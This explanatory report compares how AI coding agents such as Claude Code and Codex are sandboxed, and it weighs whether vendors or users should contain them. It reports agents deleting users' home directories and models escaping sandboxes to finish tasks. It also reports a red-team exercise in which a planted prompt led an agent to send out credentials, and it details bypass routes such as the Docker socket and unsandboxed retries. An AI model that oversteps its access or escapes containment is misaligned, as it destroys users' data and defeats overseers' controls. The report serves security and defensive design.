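# Who should sandbox AI agents: the vendor's duty to build in containment and the user's control of the machine

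## What containing an agent means, and who is in a position to do it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task on a computer by choosing its own actions. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to decide its next step. These actions take effect on a real machine, so a mistake can destroy data, leak it or reach someone else's systems. Engineers therefore confine agents, often in a sandbox, which is a restricted environment for the agent's code. The sandbox's limits are enforced by the operating system, a container (a package with its own view of files and network) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer). The firm that ships the agent can build in such limits, and the organisation that deploys it or the person who runs it can add them. This report is about which of them should.

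### One cleanup task

In December 2025 a developer asked Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to clean up an old repository, the folder that holds a project's code. The agent ran a command that Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduced:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

`rm` deletes files, and `-rf` makes it delete whole folders without a confirmation prompt. The first three names are folders in the project. The last, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's home directory. Docker, which makes sandboxes for agents and tells this story to promote them, says the developer lost the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, years of project files and photos, and the keychain in which macOS stores passwords. The story originated in the developer's own post on Reddit.

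The agent needed no special access to do this. *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, an article on the Italian technology site IlSoftware.it, explains that a program normally inherits the rights of the account that starts it and passes them on to the programs it launches. A coding agent that a developer starts from a terminal can therefore open the developer's private documents, login keys for other machines and cloud credentials, and it can send any of these over the network unless something else blocks it.

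An operating system's ordinary account rules can stop an agent from deleting system files, but they don't protect the user's own work, which is in files the user's account owns. Docker reports that in October 2025 the developer Mike Wolak filed a complaint that Claude Code had begun deleting from the root of his Ubuntu system, the folder that contains all others. The logs held thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders that his account did not own, but every file that it did own was gone.

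### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" to accomplish a task, whereas a conventional program follows a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Anthropic divides an agent into four components and uses filing travel expenses as the example.

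The model does the reasoning, such as reading a receipt and working out what to do with it. The harness holds the instructions and guardrails, such as a rule never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. Tools are the services the model can use, in this case the expense software it needs to file the receipt. The environment is where the agent runs and which files, websites and systems it can reach. The same agent has different access and poses different risks on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

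Engineers often use "harness" broadly, as this section does, to mean the software around the model that runs its loop, passes on its tool calls and applies rules to them. A model only produces output, so it cannot delete a file unless another program passes its `rm -rf` command to the shell, the program that executes typed commands. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, puts permission checks and the choice of sandbox in the same layer of the harness, the one that determines when a proposed action may be carried out. Whoever writes the harness therefore decides whether the agent starts inside a sandbox, even though the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits. "Execution environment" here means the machine, files, network and credentials within which the agent's actions take effect.

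In the December case, the model wrote a stray argument, the harness passed it on, the shell expanded `~/` to the path of the home directory, and the execution environment contained that directory. Changing any one of the four could have saved the files. A better model might have left the argument out, a stricter harness or shell tool could have refused it, and an environment without the home directory would have had nothing of value to delete.

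### Tendencies, questions and limits

Safeguards that work on the model, such as training and classifiers, change what the agent is likely to do. A classifier is a second model that inspects inputs or proposed actions and flags suspicious ones. Anthropic's engineers acknowledge in *How we contain Claude across products* that such measures "shape only what the agent tends to do", and the company's self-reported figures support this. On a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in what the agent reads, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, rising to 5–6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. The classifier that approves actions on the user's behalf in Claude Code missed about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than anyone asked.

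With a permission prompt, the harness pauses, shows a person the proposed action and waits for approval. Its effectiveness depends on how carefully the person reads it. Anthropic's engineers report from their own usage data that users approved roughly 93% of prompts. Most of those actions were presumably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. The engineers also claim that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, which is known as approval fatigue. Prompts can also fail without fatigue, as in Docker's account of Wolak, who had left them switched on.

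Containment limits what the agent can reach, whatever the model attempts. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes containment from approval prompts. The sandbox sets the technical boundary, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. If the December command had run in a sandbox that exposed only the project folder, the model would have made the same mistake, but the developer's documents would have survived. The project might still have been damaged, since an agent that edits code needs permission to change it.

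Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access, because an agent with an open connection could send out the keys it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and regain network access. Rules about where data may go are called egress controls. Together, the file and network limits set the blast radius, the most damage the agent could do with the access it has.

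Containment has gaps. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) points out that isolation does not govern how an agent uses the tools available inside the sandbox. If the agent may write to the customer database, a sandbox will not stop it from writing nonsense there. An agent can also cause harm outside the sandbox later. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes an agent that plants malicious code in a package inside the project folder. The user's editor later runs that package outside the sandbox when the user saves a file. The same article explains that Codex by default lets commands read widely across the disk, because compilers and build tools depend on files outside the project. As a result, configuration files with secret keys may stay readable. Sandboxing is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim that an agent runs in a sandbox means little without a list of what the sandbox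 still allows.

Products also ship with overrides, settings that let a user or administrator loosen or remove the vendor's limits. These settings are easy to confuse. The Codex setting `danger-full-access` removes the boundary on files and network access. Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` removes the permission prompts but leaves any existing boundary in place. There may be no such boundary, so Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* tells people who use that flag to run the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a comparable sandbox.

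### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's engineers sort the risks by origin. A user may direct the agent to do harm, either out of malice or by asking for a destructive command without understanding it. The model may also misbehave, which they define as taking a harmful action that no one requested. They write that better models make fewer plain errors but are also better at finding routes nobody thought to block, and they have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. Outside attackers may target the software in ordinary ways or use prompt injection, in which instructions planted in content the agent reads lead it to act against the user's wishes. An email might contain instructions for the agent sorting an inbox to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers,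 says the attack is possible when a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

Real cases do not always fit one heading, and the choice of heading suggests who is to blame. The developer whose Mac was wiped had asked for a tidy repository, not an empty home directory, so the model misbehaved by Anthropic's definition. Docker describes the agent as doing "exactly what it was told", which would make the incident a careless user's mistake, but that reading is hard to sustain given what the developer asked for.

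An exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026 combined all the origins, with an attacker, an incautious user and a compliant model. A researcher tricked an employee into launching Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's safeguards had little to catch because they look for departures from what the user wants, and the user had supplied the instruction. The engineers conclude that only limits on the environment could have prevented this. An agent cannot send out credentials that are kept outside its sandbox, regardless of who wants them sent.

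Isolation that the user sets up protects against a faulty model, hidden instructions and the user's own mistakes. But a malicious user can leave it off, so only a limit that the user cannot remove will constrain them. The Frontier Model Forum sets this problem aside by confining its brief to agents that people deploy for benign purposes.

### Who controls what

Six parties could set limits on an agent, and each controls something different. The last column below shows how each party's powers apply to the case of the deleted home directory.

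| Party | What it controls | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider, which trains the model | Training and the classifiers that accompany the model | Train the model to check paths before deleting |
| Vendor, which ships the agent product | The harness: its defaults, its prompts, and whether a sandbox starts with the agent | Confine deletions to the project folder |
| Tool maker | What a tool can do and which requests it accepts | Offer deletion that moves files to the Trash |
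| Deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work | Accounts, credentials, network and company-wide settings | Allow the agent only on machines without personal files |
| User, who runs the agent | The task, the folder, the answers to prompts, any overrides left open | Start the agent in a virtual machine |
| Operating-system maker | The rights a program starts with and the mechanisms that restrict them | Give agents an account of their own |

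The Frontier Model Forum's list includes developers, deployers, tool and harness providers, users, and third parties such as the merchants whose sites an agent visits. It leaves out operating-system makers, though vendors rely on them heavily. The sandboxes in both Claude Code and Codex, for example, use Seatbelt, a mechanism built into macOS. Microsoft has recently taken a more active part. Microsoft (2025) described a separate standard account for agents on Windows, part of a feature that stays off until the user enables it. In October 2026 the company made Microsoft Execution Containers generally available. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports that with these containers, an agent's developer declares which resources the agent may use, the operating system enforces the declaration, and the agent cannot change its own rights. Company administrators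 could not yet set their own limits at launch, but Millward's (2026) *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* reports that Microsoft promised those policies "soon".

One principle in Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* is that an agent must never hold more rights than the user who starts it. The agent that wiped the Mac would have met this requirement, since it used only the user's rights. Containment depends instead on another of Microsoft's principles, least privilege, under which an agent should get only the access its task requires.

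One party can hold several of these roles. Anthropic and OpenAI are both model providers and vendors, while other vendors ship a harness around a model that someone else trained. A developer working alone is both user and deployer. Vendors and users also know different things. The vendor knows how the harness behaves but cannot tell which folder holds the only copy of someone's photos. The user does, but may have no idea which actions the harness allows.

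### Ability, duty and liability

The table shows only who can contain an agent, not who ought to or who should bear the loss when nobody did. Disputes about agents often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. That a vendor could have shipped a sandbox does not show that it had a duty to, and a user's approval of a command does not settle who should bear the loss. The Frontier Model Forum comes close to merging ability and duty when it says that guidance should address each actor on the layers over which it has "direct control and responsibility". Responsibility for a layer needs a separate argument, because settings and code establish only who controls it.

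*Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (Exame, 2026) reports that the technology in the new Windows containers enforces a rule, but the company using it must still choose the rule and decide who is responsible when the agent gets something wrong. Liability doesn't always depend on breaching a duty, since some legal rules make a party pay without any finding that it acted wrongly. Where no rule applies, the loss stays with whoever suffered it. In December 2025 that was the developer, only because the disk was the developer's.

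One of the two main positions on who has the duty to contain an agent is that the vendor must ship it with working containment switched on, because limits on what the product can access are part of the product. On this view, users may adjust those limits but should not have to build them.

On the other view, whoever controls the machine must decide what an agent on it may access, and should enforce that decision with isolation that does not depend on the agent's vendor. The vendor must honestly describe what the agent does and needs, and should not impose limits that the machine's owner cannot remove.

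## Containment built into the product

OpenAI and Anthropic both build containment into their agents, but not every product turns it on by default. Outsiders rely heavily on the companies' own descriptions of how it works. Willison has complained that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard for him to know how far to trust them. He praised Anthropic's account of its designs as an exception.

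### One command in Codex

Suppose a user asks Codex to add a charting library to a web project. The model proposes `npm install chart.js`, a command that downloads the library from a public registry and saves it in the project folder. By default, Codex lets the command save files in that folder but blocks the download.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that before any command runs, Codex picks its starting mode by checking whether the folder is under version control, meaning that a tool such as Git keeps a history of the files. If it is, Codex recommends `workspace-write`, which lets the agent edit files and run commands inside the project. Otherwise it recommends `read-only`. OpenAI doesn't give the reason, but a user can usually reverse a bad edit when Git has the earlier version.

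In `workspace-write` mode, the agent can write to the project folder and to temporary folders such as `/tmp`. The project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders stay read-only. `.git` holds the project's history and Git's settings, and the other two hold configuration for agents. Anthropic protects a similar list in Claude Code, explaining that a command that could edit such files could grant itself permissions or plant code that later runs outside the sandbox.

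When the model proposes `npm install`, Codex starts the command with reduced rights, which the operating system enforces. On macOS it uses `sandbox-exec`, which applies a Seatbelt profile listing what the command may do. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, which gives the command a restricted view of the machine, and seccomp, which filters the requests a program can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Any program that npm starts inherits the same limits. This matters because packages can contain installation scripts written by people the user has never heard of.

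npm then tries to contact the registry and fails, because the default sandbox has no network access. Codex can ask the user to let the command through. OpenAI (2026), describing how its own staff use Codex, writes that a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. If the user refuses, the agent has to manage without the library.

A user who tires of these requests can turn on network access in the configuration file, which allows much more than approving one download. Commands then have unrestricted outbound access unless the user also turns on a proxy, a program that is off by default and passes traffic only to permitted domains. Web search is a separate tool that by default returns results from an index OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces the agent's exposure to planted instructions, but OpenAI still advises users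 to treat the results as untrusted.

Codex also has a cloud version, which runs in containers hosted by OpenAI and cannot reach the user's computer. An initial setup phase can use the network to install what the project needs, along with any secret keys the user has configured. Codex removes the keys before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

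### The missing mechanism on Windows

Codex had no Windows sandbox when David Wiesen joined its engineering team in September 2025. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen recalls that Windows users could either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or give the agent full access. OpenAI could build on existing mechanisms on macOS and Linux, but none of the several mechanisms in Windows suited a coding agent.

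AppContainer, Microsoft's sandbox for apps, works for programs whose needs are known in advance, whereas a coding agent may run any compiler or package manager. Windows Sandbox opens a disposable virtual desktop, but Codex has to work with the user's real project and tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include the feature. OpenAI also considered marking the project folder as "low integrity" so that a low-trust agent could write only there, but this would have let every other low-trust program on the computer write there too.

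The first prototype gave the sandbox its own identity, which could write only to the project and other folders the user had listed. Before each write, Windows checked the user's rights and then the sandbox's. This design didn't need administrator rights, but its network limit was weak. Codex set environment variables, which many programs read to learn how to connect, so that web traffic went to a dead address, but a program could ignore them and open its own connection. Wiesen calls the limit "advisory" and writes that his team did not design it to withstand hostile code.

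The redesign runs commands under separate Windows accounts that Codex creates, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. The network limit no longer depends on a program's cooperation, but an administrator has to approve the setup. OpenAI's *Windows*, a documentation page from May 2026, warns that a company's policies may forbid new accounts or firewall changes. Codex then falls back to the weaker version, so a company's security rules can leave users with less containment.

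OpenAI appears to be changing the design again. Navigara (2026), a site that collects software changes, lists a Codex change of 17 September that labels both versions "legacy" and refers to a newer one named MXC. MXC seems to stand for Microsoft Execution Containers, but the listing is weak evidence of how Codex now behaves on users' machines.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's engineers decide how strongly to isolate an agent partly by asking whether the user could judge what it is about to do. They reached different answers for three products.

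claude.ai, the company's chat service, can write and run code on Anthropic's servers. The code runs in a gVisor container. gVisor handles many of a program's requests to the operating system itself, which keeps the program away from the server's own kernel. The container lasts for one session and has no access to the user's disk, so a stray deletion there costs the user very little. The engineers spent most of their effort before launch on protecting Anthropic's systems and keeping customers apart from one another. In return for this safety, the agent has no lasting workspace and cannot work directly on the user's files.

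Claude Code runs on the user's own machine. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. The engineers thought this would work because most of its users are developers, who understand shell commands such as `rm -rf`. By their account, users developed approval fatigue within weeks, and they responded by building a sandbox on Seatbelt and bubblewrap.

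This sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026. In an ordinary session, `npm install chart.js` brings up a permission prompt, and once the user approves it, the command runs with all the user's rights. To turn the sandbox on, the user types `/sandbox` and chooses a mode. In auto-allow mode, the same command starts without a prompt but can write only to the project, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Its network traffic must go through a proxy outside the sandbox, and Claude Code asks the user about the registry's domain the first time npm tries to reach it. If the user approves, the domain is open for the rest of the session, and the command stays inside the sandbox.

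The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. Several kinds of helper program run with the user's full access, including hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) and local MCP servers (which connect the agent to other software through the Model Context Protocol). Sandboxed commands can read most of the disk. The sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to hide, so the user has to name them.

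Both companies use stronger isolation when the agent runs on their servers. Claude Code's cloud version runs each session in a sandbox, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how this version keeps Git credentials out of the agent's reach. The agent sends its changes to a proxy, which checks, for instance, that they are going to the permitted branch. The proxy attaches the real credential and passes the request to GitHub only after these checks succeed.

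Claude Cowork, the third design, is for office workers. Anthropic's engineers did not expect them to judge a command like `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` from a folder and all its subfolders. They concluded that the boundary should be absolute and always on if the typical user lacks the expertise to approve exceptions.

The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The agent could see only two folders on the computer, the one the user had selected and a settings folder. Passwords and keys stayed in the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last option would have stopped the December cleanup from deleting anything, though an agent could presumably still overwrite a file with nonsense.

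In the first version of Cowork, the harness's agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. The engineers saw a security advantage in this because no process outside the machine could grant an exception to its limits. Claude Code has a process outside the sandbox that decides for each command whether to enforce the limits, and a planted instruction or a click from a tired user can cause it to run a command unconfined.

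Running the agent loop inside the virtual machine also made Cowork fragile. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and could not help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop out to run directly on the user's computer and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers out, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when it was updated, and because some of them had to connect to databases or other programs on the computer.

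The engineers judge that moving the loop weakened security very little, because the virtual machine still limits all the code the agent runs. That seems right for a command like `npm install`. But Anthropic gave up the property its engineers had singled out, and they do not explain what now stops the process outside the virtual machine from granting exceptions. The MCP servers are a clearer loss of containment. Cowork treats them as ordinary software the user chose to install and lets administrators decide which ones to permit.

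### What is on by default

The table draws on OpenAI's June 2026 documentation for Codex, Anthropic's October 2026 documentation for Claude Code, and Anthropic's May 2026 engineering account of claude.ai and Cowork.

| Product and date | Default state | File limits | Network limits | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer, June 2026 | On | Writes only to the project and temporary folders; none in `read-only`; reads almost anywhere | Off | User can approve exceptions or remove the sandbox |
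| Codex cloud, June 2026 | On | Container with no access to the user's computer | On during setup, then off | User can enable internet access |
| Claude Code on the user's computer, October 2026 | Off; unavailable on native Windows | When on: writes only to the project, a temporary folder and added folders; reads almost anywhere | When on: asks about each new domain | User can approve a retry outside the sandbox or exempt chosen commands |
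| claude.ai code execution, May 2026 | On | Temporary container with no access to the user's computer | Set by Anthropic on its servers | No setting opens the user's disk |
| Claude Cowork, May 2026 | On | Code reaches only the folders the user selects | List of permitted domains | User can select more folders and add connectors |

Claude Code is the only one of the five products that leaves containment off until the user turns it on. Codex does much the same job for much the same people and has it on by default, so users' expertise alone cannot explain the difference. OpenAI's choice is evidence that a coding agent can ship with a sandbox running, though whether vendors ought to choose the stricter default is a separate question.

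Even when the user has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, the program by default runs commands without it if a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported. A setting called `failIfUnavailable` makes the program exit instead. Anthropic also suggests testing the sandbox by asking the agent to create a file in the home directory and checking whether the attempt fails. Codex has a command that runs any program in its sandbox, so a user can test the limits before relying on them to contain an agent.

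### Overrides and the people who can forbid them

Users can change Codex's approval and sandbox settings with flags, which are options added when starting a program. `--ask-for-approval never` stops the requests for approval but leaves the sandbox in place, so a command that needs more access fails. `--sandbox danger-full-access` removes the sandbox. `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` removes both, and OpenAI has given it the alias `--yolo`. OpenAI labels this option "not recommended" but tells people to use it when they run Codex in a container that already provides the isolation they need. Codex's own Linux sandbox may fail to start in such a container.

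Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` leaves the sandbox on if the user had turned it on, but makes it easier to bypass. When a command fails in the sandbox, the model can try to run it again outside, which normally brings up a prompt marked "unsandboxed". With prompts skipped, the retry goes ahead, and so do connections to domains that nobody has approved. A user can prevent both by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false and turning on a strict list of domains.

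Even with that flag set, Claude Code requires approval to remove the root folder or the home directory, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a documentation page from June 2026. The check is meant to catch deletions like the one that wiped the developer's Mac in December 2025, which targeted the home directory. But it works only if Claude Code recognises the target, so a deletion inside a script could presumably go unnoticed.

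Some overrides are easy to create by accident. A user tired of approving downloads might write a rule that always allows `curl`, a common download program. Anthropic warns that such a rule also lets the agent retry the command outside the sandbox without a prompt.

In a company, an administrator can take some of these choices away. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes managed defaults, which users can change during a session, from requirements, which they cannot. The administrator lists the permitted sandbox modes and approval policies. Leaving `danger-full-access` and `never` off the lists blocks both settings and `--yolo`. If a user asks for a forbidden value, Codex substitutes a permitted one and notifies the user. OpenAI reports that it requires the sandbox for its own staff, blocks the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and makes Codex ask before contacting an unfamiliar domain.

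These requirements work only if they reach the employee's machine. OpenAI lets administrators set them in the cloud, and Codex fetches them when an employee signs in and keeps a signed copy on the machine. If Codex has no valid copy and cannot reach the service, it runs without the cloud requirements. An administrator who needs the ban to hold even then has to install the requirements on each computer, for instance through the company's device-management software.

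Anthropic's equivalent is a group of three managed settings that developers cannot reverse. One turns the sandbox on, one makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox cannot start, and one stops it from retrying commands outside the sandbox. But where a setting is a list, Claude Code combines the company's entries with the developer's. A company can lock the lists of readable folders and permitted domains, but not `excludedCommands`, the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, so a developer can still exempt a command from a mandatory sandbox. OpenAI's Codex similarly lets users write rules that allow particular commands to run outside the sandbox, and a company can override such a rule only with a stricter one of its own.

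Code that a developer downloads from a stranger may also include a Claude Code settings file with entries that loosen the sandbox. Since version 2.1.285, Claude Code ignores those entries wherever an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory. A developer working alone, without an administrator, must know which settings to lock to get the same protection.

Even the strictest managed settings restrict only the agent, so an employee can still open a terminal and type the forbidden command by hand. Users working on their own computers can lift every limit in Codex or Claude Code. In practice, the vendor's defaults matter most for these users, since nobody else will set limits for them.

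### The 84% figure

When Anthropic announced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, it claimed the sandbox had cut permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic attributes the figure to its "internal usage" and gives no number of users or sessions. If the figure is accurate, an employee who used to see 100 prompts would now see 16.

The number of prompts was certain to fall, because in auto-allow mode a command that runs inside the sandbox generally needs no prompt. The percentage shows how much of the staff's ordinary work fits within the sandbox's boundary, which matters because people will turn off a sandbox that constantly interrupts them. It does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. The `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag would remove nearly 100% of prompts without containing anything. Anthropic's employees may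 also use the tool differently than its customers do.

The same announcement claimed that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated", so a compromised agent could not steal a developer's keys for logging in to other machines. Anthropic's later documentation, from October 2026, is more careful. It describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary" and warns that commands can read credential files by default, and that allowing access to a broad domain such as github.com may let data leak out. Anthropic's reports of models leaving a sandbox to finish a task are another reason for caution.

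### What containment costs

Some ordinary tools fail inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic's troubleshooting list includes Docker, most database drivers and, on macOS, Git connections over SSH. Google's and GitHub's command-line tools may also fail on macOS. The usual remedy is to add the tool to `excludedCommands`, after which it runs with the user's full access. Exempting Docker is especially risky because access to its control socket amounts to access to the whole machine. Each exemption removes an obstacle for the developer, but also for anyone who has taken control of the agent.

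Support also varies by platform. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation described a native Windows sandbox for Claude Code as "planned", but it still didn't exist five months later. Windows users have to run the program inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows, or set up a container. On some versions of Ubuntu, a popular form of Linux, a security restriction stops bubblewrap from working until the user installs an extra profile. If that fails, OpenAI offers a command that enables the sandbox by lifting the restriction for the whole machine, which weakens Ubuntu's own protection.

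Every sandbox a vendor builds adds code that may contain flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had consented. In the simplest case, an attacker put a hook in a project's settings file. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the hook before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the program wait for the user's answer. Its engineers write that established components such as gVisor and seccomp have held up across their products, and that the failures came from parts they built themselves, including the filter behind a data leak from Cowork. This is a reason for vendors to build sandboxes from well-tested parts, and a reason not to assume that a sandbox is sound because the agent's maker supplied it.

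Isolation can also hide the agent from the people responsible for monitoring it. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software (EDR), which monitors the programs on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked Anthropic why their EDR could not monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that contained the agent also blocked the monitoring software, which could detect only one opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of what happened, but its engineers concede that these logs do not replace live monitoring.

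Codex runs on an employee's computer without a virtual machine around it, and endpoint software can raise alerts about what it does. OpenAI's security team uses these alerts alongside Codex's own logs. An alert shows that a process started or a file changed, and the logs record what the user asked for and which actions someone approved. Codex exports these logs only if the employer turns the export on.

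## Isolation set up by the user

Users can also contain an agent with tools that its vendor neither supplied nor configured. The software consultancy Scott Logic distinguishes two levels of sandboxing. Claude Code and Codex sandbox individual shell commands, while the harness runs outside the sandbox with the user's full rights. A user can instead run the whole harness inside a sandbox, so that every program it launches inherits the limits.

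The choice matters most for the parts of an agent that a sandbox for shell commands doesn't cover. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude Code's Read tool can still open a file that the user has forbidden the sandbox to read. If the whole program runs in a container that lacks the file, no part of the agent can open it.

The lightest way to isolate all of Claude Code, including its hooks and MCP servers, is to run it inside the sandbox runtime, the package Anthropic used to build Claude Code's own sandbox. This closes the gaps left by sandboxing only shell commands, but the user still relies on Anthropic's code to enforce the boundary.

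Sandboxing at either level stops actions that a list of permitted commands would let through. In *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think*, Alderson imagines an agent that may edit project files and run `go test`, a command that runs a project's tests. If the agent wrongly decided to free disk space, it could write a "test" that deletes the home directory and then run it with `go test`. A rule that matches command names would allow this because `go test` is permitted.

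### From a separate account to a separate machine

The means of isolation differ in how much the agent shares with the host, the computer on which the user works.

The simplest form of isolation is a separate user account. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from a team that tests AI systems by attacking them, recommends running agent tools as their own user where possible. In the December 2025 case, `~/` would then have meant the agent's home directory instead of the developer's. The agent still shares the kernel, installed programs and network connection with the user, and it can read any file open to all accounts. A separate account needs no extra software, but the user has to open the project folder to both accounts and keep the other folders closed. Small programs such as nono and sandbox-run use operating system mechanisms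 to restrict an agent within the user's own account. The software company VirtusLab notes that most tools of this kind do not isolate the network.

A container gives the agent its own file system, shell and programming tools, but it shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let code escape. The user chooses which host folders to mount, or make available inside the container. Most of the effort goes into moving a development environment into the container. Scott Logic says this can be straightforward, a lot of work or not reasonably feasible, depending on the project. A dev container makes the move easier because the editor's windows stay on the host while its tools run inside. Anthropic rates the effort of setting one up as "medium". Ready-made containers also need checking. VirtusLab found that one project, Agent of Empires, runs the agent as root, the container's most powerful account,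 and leaves it on the host's network.

gVisor, which Anthropic uses for claude.ai, leaves less of the host's kernel open to attack, though a mistake in gVisor could still let the agent out. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to an ordinary container but considers its guarantees potentially weaker than those of a virtual machine. It can also complicate development. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Agentics*, a blog post by a developer who sells hosted agents, gives gVisor's awkward support for Docker as the only reason for not switching to a provider that uses it.

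A virtual machine has its own kernel, so hostile code must break through the software that runs the machine before it can reach the host. A microVM is a stripped-down version that starts quickly. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, written for the security company Pillar Security, list start-up times of about 150 milliseconds for one microVM service and 90 for a container service. At those speeds, start-up causes little delay. VirtusLab considers upkeep the main burden, since users may have to manage snapshots, layered disk images and file sharing, tasks few application developers do routinely. Packaged products such as Docker Sandboxes do some of this work for them. The University of Cambridge tells its staff that Docker Sandboxes are lightweight virtual machines, despite the name Docker. But a Linux virtual machine on a Mac cannot be used to test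 native Mac applications, as Prasakis (2026) acknowledges in *SideKernel* about a microVM built for running Claude Code.

A user can run an agent on a separate machine, such as a spare computer or a rented server, which shares neither kernel nor disk with the user's own computer. Willison (2025), in *Living dangerously with Claude*, argues that the best sandboxes run on someone else's computer, because the worst outcome is then damage to that computer. Willison gave Claude Code a fresh container on a separate machine, told it to get a new model working there, and went to breakfast while it worked. The job took 40 minutes and three more prompts.

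The user has to send their code to the remote machine, where it can still leak. Willison worries less than most about this because most of the code he sends is already public. If the agent's vendor runs the machine, the user again depends on the vendor for containment. Building an equivalent service can take a month, according to 12 Grams of Carbon, whose author has a commercial interest in saying so.

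### One task in three set-ups

These methods all protect the host from the agent, but they don't protect what the user puts inside the boundary. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in an online shop's code. The project folder contains a password for a test database, and the developer's home directory contains cloud credentials. The agent reads the documentation for a package the shop uses, where an attacker has planted an instruction to collect any keys and send them to an outside address.

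The table shows what the agent could do if it followed the instruction or made a serious mistake. In the project-only container, the agent can reach only the model provider and a package registry over the network. The last column adds the cloud credentials, access to the cloud service, and the Docker socket, which programs use to send commands to Docker.

| | On the host | Project-only container | Container with credentials and socket |
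|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Every file the developer's account can open, including the cloud credentials | The project, including the test password, and the container's own files | The project and the cloud credentials; through the socket, the host's files |
| Destroy | Every file the account can delete, and anything in the cloud that the credentials can delete | The project, including work not yet saved elsewhere | The project and the same cloud resources; through the socket, the host's files and other containers |
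| Send out | Anything it can read, to any address | Anything it can read, to the permitted addresses | Anything it can read, to any address, through a new container |

The project-only container defeats the planted instruction because it holds no cloud credentials to collect and its network rules block the attacker's address. A stray `rm -rf ~/` would delete only the container's home directory. But the agent can still damage the project, and the text it reads goes to the model provider for processing. Alderson is concerned about secrets that reach an agent's logs this way, for instance when a program crashes and prints its settings.

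Developers often have a good reason to mount the Docker socket. The shop's test might use Testcontainers, a tool that starts a temporary database in Docker. But Alderson explains that an agent with access to the socket can tell Docker to start a second container with the host's disk mounted and an unrestricted network connection. The first container's limits don't apply to the second. On Linux, Docker normally runs with administrator rights, so the agent could change system files that the developer's own account can't change.

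This container still protects against simple accidents. A mistaken `rm -rf ~/` would not delete the developer's documents, because the command would not go through the socket. The protection fails when an attacker directs the agent to use the socket, or when the agent finds that route while trying to finish its task. Anthropic has seen models escape a sandbox to finish a task, so a developer can't assume that an agent won't use the socket.

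Stronger isolation doesn't solve the problem of mounted credentials. Cohen and Fogel write that a microVM with mounted AWS credentials, which give access to Amazon's cloud, is not meaningfully more secure than a container with the same ones. This is true for the cloud account, since the credentials work equally well from either, but the microVM would still protect the host's disk better.

Both holes have remedies. For the socket, Alderson recommends a disposable virtual machine with its own copy of Docker, so the agent can start containers without controlling the host's Docker. For credentials, NVIDIA advises starting the sandbox without any and supplying only those the task needs, preferably through a service that issues short-lived ones. 12 Grams of Carbon gives its agents placeholders, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real key to approved requests, as in Claude Code's cloud version.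 But the agent can still use a key it never holds, so a proxy that approves every cloud request would also pass on a request to delete the shop's database.

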